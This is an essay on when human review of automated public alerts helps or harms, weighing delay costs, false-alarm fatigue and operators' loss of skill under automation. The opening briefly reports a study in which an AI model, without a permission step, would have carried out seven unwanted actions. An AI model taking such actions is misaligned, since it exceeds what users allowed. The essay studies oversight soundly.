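Yan's results are also a good reply to the critics. Without a permission step, the assistant would have carried out all seven unwanted actions. People who approved each action blocked 60 per cent of the unwanted ones and still let through 94 per cent of those the task required. Their decisions were far from perfect, but they plainly changed outcomes.

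Green's own article also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and studies in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better together where people alone had outperformed the AI.

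The second step of the argument also does not seem to apply to some warning offices. Japan's tsunami staff correct the earthquake readings themselves before they approve a forecast, so they see the data and stay in practice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* accepts that people can oversee narrow tools, where they only have to decide whether the output makes sense in a wider context. A river model is a narrow tool. The paper objects to general-purpose AI that takes over the analysis itself.

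So the argument works well against untested oversight, but much less well against oversight in general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes to the other extreme and holds that safety-critical AI should always have a "well-implemented" human in the loop. "Always" can't be right for earthquake alerts, and "well-implemented" leaves the critics' question open.

An agency could settle that question for its own system if it counted the harm its staff cause as well as the harm they prevent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the occurrence and severity of harms, including those that human intervention introduces. Suppose a duty officer had the same success rates as Yan's approvers, and the software drafted 100 alerts a year. If ten were false, the officer would stop six false alerts and block about five real ones, which would do more harm than good if a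 missed flood were much worse than a false alarm. If fifty were false, the officer would stop thirty and block about three real ones. An equally skilled approver could therefore be justified in one office and not in another, depending on how many of the drafted alerts are false.

Measuring those rates from live alerts would take far too long in some systems. At ShakeAlert, a reviewer would have had one chance in six years to stop a wholly false alert. Evaluators could measure the rates much sooner by planting errors in realistic drills. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluators measure the quality of the intervention, the time it takes, the mental load and how well the system recovers, as well as the errors caught. For warnings, the agency would have to run some drills at three in the morning and repeat the drills over several years to see whether skill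 declines.

The critics would be right about oversight in general if well-equipped, well-practised staff still missed most of the planted errors or delayed too many real alerts. If such staff caught most of the errors in time while poorly supported staff did not, the fault would lie in how agencies set up oversight. The studies described here favour the second explanation, but none tested a warning office. FEMA could start collecting the missing evidence by sometimes including a wrong draft alert in its monthly proficiency test.

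## What a late alert costs and what a false alert costs

A duty officer whose review stops six false alerts and five real ones a year also delays every real alert that goes out. A short calculation shows when the review prevents more harm than it causes.

### When a review is worth the wait

Suppose software detects a danger, and an agency can either send the alert at once or have a person review it first. Six quantities matter:

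- p, the chance that the detection is real
- F, the cost of a false alert
- D, the cost of delaying a real alert while the person reviews it
- L, the cost of a missed alert
- c, the share of false detections that the reviewer stops
- m, the share of real detections that the reviewer wrongly holds back

If the agency sends every alert immediately, each false detection costs F. A detection is false with probability 1 − p, so the average cost per detection is (1 − p)F.

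With a reviewer, the agency incurs F only for false detections that the reviewer fails to catch, which cost (1 − p)(1 − c)F on average. But review adds an average cost of p[(1 − m)D + mL] for real detections, because the reviewer holds back a share m of them, at a cost of L each, and delays the rest, at a cost of D each.

Review pays when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − c)F from both leaves:

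(1 − p)cF > p[(1 − m)D + mL]

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping false alerts, and the right side is the harm the reviewer causes when handling real ones.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, a false alert costs 1 unit and a missed alert costs 50. The reviewer stops 80 per cent of false detections and wrongly holds back 5 per cent of real ones. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the rule behaves.

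| | Nine in ten detections are real (p = 0.9) | One in twenty is real (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by stopping false alerts | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.76 |
| Harm done by holding back real alerts | 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.125 |
| Harm done by delaying real alerts | 0.9 × 0.95 × D = 0.855D | 0.05 × 0.95 × D = 0.0475D |
| Does review pay? | Never | Yes, if D is below about 13.4 |

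Even an instant human review does 28 times as much harm as good when nine in ten detections are real. If only one in twenty is real, review does more good than harm as long as the delay causes less than about 27 per cent of the harm that a missed alert would.

With these costs and error rates, an instant review breaks even when about 24 per cent of detections are real. If the reviewer caught every false alert, that figure would rise only to 29 per cent. If the reviewer still missed some false alerts but blocked 1 per cent of real ones instead of 5, it would rise to 62 per cent. When a missed alert costs so much more than a false one, an agency gains more from a reviewer who rarely blocks real alerts than from one who catches every false one.

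### Good sensors, rare floods and fast earthquakes

The chance that a detection is real depends on how often the river floods as well as on the gauge. Suppose a gauge never misses a flood but gives a false reading on one in a hundred nights without a flood. If the river floods one night in fifty, about two thirds of the detections are real, and a reviewer would do more harm than good at the costs above. If it floods one night in a thousand, only about one detection in eleven is real, and a quick review is worthwhile.

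A better gauge can reverse that answer. If it gave a false reading on only one quiet night in a thousand, about half the detections on the second river would be real, and the reviewer would do more harm than good. ShakeAlert is far more reliable than that, having sent about 170 real alerts before its first wholly false one.

Speed of onset affects D. If review uses up all the warning time, a delayed alert is as bad as a missed one, so D equals L. When only one detection in twenty is real, the harm on the right side then rises to 2.5, against a benefit of 0.76, so review does more harm than good even with that many false detections.

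As a rough guide, suppose that the harm from a delay is proportional to the share of warning time lost. The same reviewer could then spend up to 48 minutes checking a flood alert with three hours' warning, four minutes on a tornado alert with 15 minutes' warning, and less than three seconds on an earthquake alert with ten seconds' warning.

### What the minutes buy

Real warning time probably does not lose its value so evenly. The best evidence comes from American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2008) analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002 in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*. Warnings were associated with fewer injuries, with reductions of more than 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes. At longer lead times, deaths were higher than with no warning, but this result depended on five deadly tornadoes,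 and Simmons and Sutter do not consider it robust.

People's behaviour may explain why extra minutes stop helping. According to the National Academies, people who get a warning ask others whether it is true, gather their family and collect supplies before acting on it, and they do this faster when they have less time. The National Academies cite research that puts the best lead time for a tornado warning at 15 minutes to just over 30, because people given much longer are less likely to act promptly.

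The harm from a five-minute review therefore varies widely from storm to storm. A forecaster who expects a tornado in 40 minutes might lose nothing by checking a second radar. If the tornado is eight minutes away, the same check could use up most of the useful warning time.

Leaving an area takes longer than going down to a basement. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, used records from 580,000 phones to study evacuation during the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, which killed 137 people in February 2024. In the areas that got the first alert, the number of connected phones fell by 80 per cent from its peak within an hour and a half. If people need that long to get out, half an hour spent confirming a fire is a serious delay. The alert may not explain the whole drop, because phones also disappeared from areas that got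 no alert, and the fire may have damaged the network.

The largest study of what an alert is worth in total, and so of L, is *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023). It combined more than 3,000 air raid alerts with minute-by-minute movements of 17 million devices between March and September 2022. People moved sharply within minutes of an alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that this response prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 per cent of those that occurred. This means casualties were about a quarter to a third lower than they would have been if nobody had responded. The movements were observed directly, but the number of casualties prevented comes from a model of how movement affects harm.

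Earthquake warnings lose their value more abruptly, because people need 5 to 15 seconds to take cover. Cutting a warning from 40 seconds to 30 should do little harm, while cutting it from 12 to 2 would remove nearly all of its benefit. The number of injuries those ten seconds prevent is much less certain than the equivalent figure for tornadoes.

### Do people stop listening?

A false alert can make people lose sleep, take an unnecessary drive or miss a morning's work, and it may also make them ignore the next real one. Tornado researchers have looked hardest for this "cry wolf" effect because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. That figure covers only the warnings forecasters chose to send, so it is not the p a forecaster faced before deciding.

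In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places where different shares of warnings had been false. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, after controlling for other measured factors. They could not observe whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

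For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that each ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

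These effects are large, but the sample is weak. Only 11 per cent of the people Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, and participants were older than their neighbours and more often white and female. Everyone in a county also shares the same false alarm ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 places, which could differ in many other ways. The researchers also urge caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken action. They surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most Americans, and matched their answers to five years of county records. If Trainor and colleagues' estimate applied there, people in a county where every warning was false would have had about 86 per cent lower odds of acting than people in a county where none was. Lim and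 colleagues instead estimated higher odds of acting where more warnings were false, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Differences in method could explain some of this. Lim and colleagues asked about a tornado that might have happened years earlier, so their participants had more time to forget what they did or to remember it too favourably. The counties in the study also had very high false alarm ratios, averaging about 88 per cent, so trust may already have fallen as far as it was going to.

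Respondents in both surveys did not know their local false alarm ratio. Almost two thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of their areas had ratios above 50 per cent. Lim and colleagues' participants guessed 39 per cent on average. People can hardly be discounting warnings according to a figure they get so wrong, so if the effect is real, it must work some other way, perhaps through their memory of a few particular false alarms.

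People may also forgive false alarms more readily than forecasters fear. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, but no more anger. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and some evidently agreed with both statements.

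The casualty study deserves the most weight, since it counts deaths instead of relying on memory. It supports a real but uncertain effect, with little to gain from changing the threshold for a warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in return for longer lead times, or the reverse. Even so, Lim and colleagues report that its false alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, along with its lead times and the share of tornadoes it detects. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the same trade-off.

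### Real alerts wear people out too

In Ukraine, the response to alerts faded within months. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that false alerts had not taught people to distrust the warnings, since the response fell about as much where alerts had been accurate as where the predicted attacks often failed to come. People had not switched to basements or inner rooms either. The decline was steeper where people had recently spent more time under alert, which points to fatigue. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in the period could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

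Four years into the war, few people in Kharkiv react to the sirens, according to bb.lv's *In Ukraine mobile alerts are rarely used* (2026). Residents of Kyiv said nobody can live in constant fear for years.

The formula assigns no penalty to a real alert that goes out on time. If every alert wears people out, real ones do some harm too, and a reviewer who stops only false ones will leave much of the fatigue in place. But few towns get alerts as often as Ukrainian cities do, so the effect may be small for a county that sends five a year.

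The evidence from other hazards is more limited. In Chile, the first alert on the second day of the fires had no visible effect overall. Elejalde and colleagues read this as possible fatigue, but many people had already left or could see where the fire was. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident named Becker told Nautilus that at the next alarm "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". Mullin and colleagues wrote that ShakeAlert's false alert in 2025 had confused emergency managers as well as the public. Neither account shows how many people would now ignore a real alert.

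### Adding lost trust to the bill

An agency can include lost trust by raising F, the cost of a false alert. Suppose each false alert makes 2 per cent of people ignore the next real one. If missing an alert entirely costs 50, the lost trust adds 2 per cent of 50, or 1, which raises F from 1 to 2.

If one detection in twenty is real, the agency could then accept a delay costing up to 29 instead of 13.4. If nine in ten are real, review is still far from worthwhile, because a false alert would have to cost 28, more than half as much as a missed one, to justify even an instant review. So the dispute about crying wolf matters mainly for unreliable detectors.

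Missed alerts also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service. An agency that adds lost trust to F should therefore also add some to L, which partly offsets the change.

### Who pays

The formula adds up costs that fall on different people, so an average for the whole county doesn't describe people in solid houses or people in mobile homes well. Someone in a solid house can respond to a tornado warning by going to an interior room. Official advice tells people in mobile homes to find shelter elsewhere, so a false alarm may send them out into a storm unnecessarily. A missed warning is also more likely to kill them.

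In Chile, people in rich areas left fastest, whether or not they had been warned. Judging by Elejalde and colleagues' index, the number of active phones fell to roughly a tenth of normal in unwarned rich areas and about a third in unwarned poor ones. People leaving safe areas could have slowed traffic for those escaping the fire. An alert that is correct for one district can therefore cause some of the harm of a false alert in neighbouring districts.

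The official who sends an alert may also face personal consequences. For *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, Bernfeld (2020) interviewed 15 American emergency managers, many of them personal contacts. They said an alert can lead to damaged careers, public criticism, death threats, floods of calls to emergency lines, and people switching off future alerts. A manager who expects to be blamed personally for a false alert may hold back alerts that the public would want sent. The agency would see a higher m without knowing that fear had caused it.

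Officials can also disturb fewer people by sending an alert to only some of them. During California's Tubbs Fire in 2017 and Camp Fire in 2018, which together killed more than 100 people, officials sent warnings to people who had signed up for them but sent no Wireless Emergency Alerts. Bernfeld cites a government study of four jurisdictions in which only 9 to 17 per cent of people had signed up for such warnings. The formula doesn't account for an alert that goes out on time but reaches only a small share of the town's residents.

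In Simmons and Sutter's model, expected tornado deaths were 64 per cent lower by day than late at night, according to Ashley, a geographer who studies night-time tornadoes. A missed alert is therefore likely to do the most harm late at night, when a reviewer is also likely to be slowest. An agency could reasonably require approval during the day and send alerts automatically at night.

The harm from a false alert depends on how long people believe it. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency officials mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile, and people feared for their lives for 38 minutes until officials corrected the alert. An agency that can correct mistakes within a minute or two has less to gain from checking first. In the case where one detection in twenty is real, halving the harm from a false alert cuts the delay worth accepting from 13.4 to about 5.4.

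## The level of automation at which operators lose control

The formula for when a review is worthwhile treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, however much of the work the software does. Psychologists who study automation expect those rates to rise as the software does more. In what they call the out-of-the-loop problem, people who watch a machine do a job lose the awareness and skill needed to take over, so they respond slowly or wrongly when it fails.

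The "loop" in "out-of-the-loop" is different from the one in "human-in-the-loop". Wilson and colleagues point out that the early research on poor out-of-the-loop performance was mainly about an information loop, meaning whether operators knew what was going on. Requiring a forecaster to approve every flood alert therefore doesn't prevent the problem by itself, because the forecaster can still lose track of what is going on, for instance after months without looking closely at a river gauge.

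On average, people take over from a machine less well as automation increases, and the decline may be steepest when the machine starts choosing what to do. Experiments have not found one level at which everybody loses control. Most of this evidence comes from students doing simulated tasks, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to trained staff.

### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

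*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how the problem arises in industrial plants where automatic controls handle normal running and a person takes over if something goes wrong. Plant designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is then left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which often includes emergencies.

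The decline starts with a lack of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. An operator who is out of practice also has trouble telling whether a pressure swing after an adjustment comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment.

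Operators' knowledge also fades, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on being monitored by people who had once run them by hand, and that those people's successors would never get that experience. A flood office could have the same problem. A forecaster who has only ever approved the software's forecasts has much less to compare them with than one who worked out river levels by hand for twenty years, and may be slower to notice an absurd one.

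Situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) also comes largely from doing the work, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have been watching passively and must suddenly act have to decide with very little information, as would a flood forecaster who wakes to an alarm and has ten minutes to veto an alert.

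Telling people to watch more carefully won't solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

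Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. Engineers usually install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, using more data and applying the rules faster. Nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that engineers give the operator "an impossible task" if they automate a decision because human judgement was not good enough.

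Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, flood software might replace a failing gauge's missing readings with estimates, and the forecast would look normal until the estimates were badly wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

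Mitchell and colleagues describe a modern version of this among software developers who supervise AI coding agents. Some become "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review, and then find it hard to fix even simple faults.

### Losing awareness, skill or the chance to intervene

An operator may lose control of an alert by losing awareness, skill or the practical ability to intervene, and these losses happen on very different timescales.

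| What the person has lost | How quickly it goes | What would restore it | In a flood office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Within a shift | Time to study the data | The forecaster wakes to an alert and doesn't know that the rain upstream has stopped |
| Skill | Over months or years | Practice | The forecaster reads all the data but no longer remembers how this river behaves after a dry summer |
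| Practical ability to intervene | At once, when the office changes a setting | More time, or a working way to stop or correct the alert | The forecaster knows that the alert is wrong, but people are already acting on it |

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also distinguish lost awareness from lost competence, and both from automation bias, which can lead even an expert to follow a machine's wrong advice. Lost awareness may itself take more than one form, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that people's eyes move differently when they disengage from a supervisory task than when their vigilance drops.

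The closest evidence of lost skill in checking comes from medicine. Gan and Gan report that after hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous), the detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. But if the AI did cause the decline, people can lose skill even when automation is limited to analysis, because the AI only assisted with detection and doctors still carried out the examinations.

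Airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation seem to keep their manual control better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, according to simulator research that Gan and Gan cite. In another study, of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Both findings are discouraging for warning agencies, whose staff mostly need mental skills and may have gained their experience many years ago.

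Automation is only one reason warning staff lack practice. A river that floods seriously once in ten years gives its forecaster little experience of serious floods even if the office does everything by hand. Automating the daily forecasts takes away more practice, because making them is the forecaster's main chance to learn how the river responds to rain.

Gan and Gan also show how a better machine can leave an organisation with weaker staff. In their mathematical model, people and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the organisation pays for practice only as far as it seems worthwhile. An invented example compares two checkers:

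| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better checker stops routine practice because human skill adds little while the checker works. When the checker fails, the organisation starts rebuilding skill, and the gap between the two organisations shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods. The figures are illustrative, but the loss of skill doesn't depend on carelessness, because the managers in the model know that skill is fading and decide it isn't worth preserving.

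Operators need time to use their awareness and skill. Bainbridge thought that people could shut a process down by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure developed within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. An attentive, expert seismologist watching ShakeAlert could still be unable to stop a false alert before people take cover.

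### What happens when automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested whether losing awareness makes people worse at taking over. Their participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI, and kept different amounts of control over the decisions. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

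Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to think about where the roads go when they choose a route, but not when they follow one they were given. This can happen even to people who are paying attention. For example, a forecaster could read every word of a drafted flood alert without thinking about the river.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 attempt to resolve the conflict with a meta-analysis of 18 studies. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes on later stages. They expected more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

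The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each study from least to most automated and checked whether each measure rose or fell as automation increased. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after people had to take over | −0.34 | 9 |
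| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

These averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the individual studies varied widely. Five of the nine studies that tested how well people took over from the automation found that they did worse when more had been automated. For situation awareness, five studies found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

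Six studies compared automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also chose an action or carried it out. More automation was strongly associated with worse performance after operators took over (a correlation of −0.90). The proposed explanation is that operators who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation breaks down.

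That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured how people performed after taking over. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids with manual work on a supervisory control task. The same researchers ran the other, and the participants in both were students. The correlations also show only the direction of the change, so people who took a second longer to recover could produce the same −1 as people who took a minute longer.

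### Recommending an alert and sending one

If the boundary is real, its position is awkward for warning agencies. The next table applies the boundary to four versions of the flood software.

| What the forecaster gets | What the software has done | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast that the river will probably reach 4.3 metres by five o'clock | Analysed | Human-in-the-loop |
| A draft "leave now" alert to approve or reject | Analysed and chosen | Human-in-the-loop |
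| The same alert, which will go out in ten minutes unless the forecaster stops it | Analysed, chosen and scheduled | Human-on-the-loop |
| Notice that the same alert has gone out | Analysed, chosen and sent | Fully automatic |

Operators begin to lose control between the first two rows, although a person is in the loop in both. When an office switches from forecasts to drafted alerts, the forecaster no longer has to work out what the forecast means for the town, and doing that work seems to keep people ready to take over. The office may still tell the public that nothing has changed, since a forecaster approves every alert.

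Letting a system send alerts, rather than only recommend them, may do further harm. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots tracked a target, monitored other information and fired a weapon. In two conditions, a computer located and identified the target. Pilots who still decided when to release the weapon responded faster on the monitoring task than pilots whose computer also released it. Making that decision seems to have helped them stay attentive, although response time on another task is only an indirect measure of how well they would recover from a failure.

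*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that the harm came from automating action, one stage later than the boundary proposed in the meta-analysis. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. They recovered worse when the machine had been carrying out the actions. When it had been choosing the actions, they reported less work and had better awareness. An agency can't assume that making someone press "send" would protect them as carrying out the actions by hand did in this experiment, because one click gives little practice.

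The closest recent test, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), compared automation that points out a danger with automation that deals with it. In the experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic and had to stop aircraft from getting too close. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including some that would pass safely, and the students decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts by directing one aircraft to climb. Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and the software failed on the same six in both groups.

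Students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster than students whose software both chose the action and carried it out. This agrees with the proposed boundary, but it can't show which of those two functions caused the difference.

Under either design, students resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they felt more tired or busier than usual. They caught more of these conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, whereas the same team's earlier study had found that growing trust slowed people down.

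The software in this experiment failed on one conflict in five, or about once every 15 minutes, so the students had good reason to keep checking. A person supervising a system as reliable as ShakeAlert would have much less reason to expect a failure and would probably be slower to notice one.

Supervisors get more practice with partly automated cars than with warning systems, but the research on these cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had conflicting results on drivers' workload and how much drivers looked away from the road.

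### Do trained crews escape the problem?

Nuclear control rooms provide the main evidence against the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computer system. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their performance during a failure changed as expected.

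Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Their best objection is that the automation never failed. A plant valve did not close, but the software guiding the crew kept working. In a flood office, this would be like testing forecasters on a burst embankment while their software worked. Good software might well help them, but the test wouldn't show what they would do if the software was wrong.

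They also questioned the experiment's measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference in how crews performed when the automation failed. The crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

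Neither the experiment nor the reply settles whether trained crews cope well with failed automation, and Wickens and colleagues themselves conclude that the question is open. The experiment does provide some evidence that automation can help experts deal with a fault outside the automation, which matters for warning because the danger is often real and the software often works.

The two sides had already disagreed about the meta-analysis. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of its 18 studies included anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four studies showed little sign of the expected trade-off, and in one of them, with air traffic controllers, automation affected none of the measures.

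But that study of controllers was the only one of the four that measured how people performed after taking over, so there is very little evidence either way about how professionals recover from failed automation. Jamieson and Skraaning have more experience of realistic settings than most of their opponents. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list simulator studies going back to 1997 and say that this work disillusioned them with levels of automation.

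They also doubt that one scale can describe real equipment well enough to predict what people will do with it. Several airlines defined levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped the definitions, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids in ways that don't fit a simple ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

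Even if nuclear crews escape the problem, a county emergency office might not. Gan and Gan report that to keep a licence active, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, pass an operating test every year, and regularly practise abnormal events. Nuclear crews are therefore among the best-practised operators anywhere, and they work in teams. A county coordinator who works alone and sends five alerts a year has neither advantage.

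### Storm forecasters who could choose their level

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to public warning. The researchers tested new warning software at a US government weather testbed in Oklahoma from 2014 to 2017, with 30 places for National Weather Service forecasters. The forecasters worked on live storms and on past storms replayed as if live. From 2015, emergency managers used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

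The software could outline a storm, follow its movement and estimate the chance of severe weather. After the 2015 tests, Karstens and colleagues identified four ways of sharing this work:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The forecaster makes the whole forecast |
| 2 | The forecaster draws the danger area; software can supply the rest |
| 3 | Software draws and moves the danger area; the forecaster can change the rest |
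| 4 | Software makes the whole forecast |

Unlike the ten-level scale, these levels divide up the parts of a forecast. The forecasters wanted to switch between levels as a storm changed. They tended to leave weaker storms to the software and handle the most dangerous ones by hand. The software could issue a weaker message, called an advisory, by default, but only a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning.

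Tornado forecasts stayed largely manual. In 2015 the software flagged so many possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted its suggestions and started again. They could do this because a single office rarely has more than four or five tornado warnings in force at once, which is about as many as one forecaster can maintain by hand.

Elsewhere, forecasters came to rely on the software more. In 2015 they made about 60 per cent of their forecasts by hand, but that figure includes tornadoes, so the share for other severe storms was lower. In 2016 they used level 3 for more than 80 per cent of the forecasts that the software could help with. The underlying storm predictions had changed little, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the tools, which made some ways of working easier than others. An agency may therefore change how much its staff rely on automation by redesigning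 the software's interface.

In the tests, the software sometimes lost track of a storm, especially when storms merged or split. In 2015 forecasters usually responded by taking full control of the forecast, which removed the error but increased their workload. In 2016 the software kept the forecaster's version on the screen and hid any overlapping replacement until the forecaster decided how to repair the forecast. This worked well when there were few storms, but when many were merging and splitting, the repairs became an extra task. Better tracking reduced the repairs in 2017.

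A supervisor's ability to intervene therefore depends on how many errors occur at once. A forecaster who can easily correct the forecast for one storm may be unable to correct eight, and people most need good warnings in the weather that produces eight faulty forecasts. None of the laboratory scales of automation includes the number of simultaneous errors.

Automation also helped some forecasters keep up with the weather. Those who let the software move the danger area had more time to study the radar, although some used the time to produce more forecasts. Forecasters using levels 2 and 3 still changed the written discussion and the predicted trend in probability more than 80 per cent of the time. All six emergency managers surveyed in 2017 gave the written discussion the highest possible score for its importance to their decisions.

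This result is more hopeful than the laboratory studies would suggest. The software took over a repetitive job, and the forecasters kept interpreting and explaining the storm. But Karstens and colleagues recorded only which levels forecasters used and how long they took, not how well they recovered from failures at each level. Each forecaster also took part for just one week, so the test couldn't show whether their skills would fade over several years. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues raise that worry when they ask whether editing automated forecasts is really "forecasting", and how much human skill would justify keeping people in the process.

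### Where the threshold lies

Operators lose the practical ability to intervene when the time left to stop or correct an alert is shorter than the time they need to understand the situation and act. This threshold does not correspond to a fixed level on the ten-level scale, because it depends on the danger, the operator and how much else is happening.

Awareness seems to decline more gradually, and not in every task. Automating the choice of action is the most likely cause of a steeper drop, since the result from Griffiths and colleagues agrees with the meta-analysis. But the evidence comes mostly from students, and the 1999 experiment found the harm at the next stage. Assuming a steeper drop when the choice of action is automated is reasonable for an office whose staff get little practice, but poorly supported for a well-drilled crew.

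Skill depends mainly on what people continue to practise. Japan's tsunami staff should keep theirs because they rework the software's figures before every warning. If a county bought software to draft its alerts, its coordinator would probably lose skill even if every alert required approval, because the coordinator might never have to judge a flood without the software's recommendation.

Extra time can help an operator regain awareness of the situation, but not lost skill. In the earlier worked example, a flood office with three hours' warning could spend up to 48 minutes on review. A forecaster who had just woken up could take half an hour to catch up and still have time to check a second gauge. With 15 minutes' warning of a tornado, the office could spend only four minutes on review, so the reviewer would have to be someone who was already following the storm.

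## Whether approvers and supervisors catch wrong alerts

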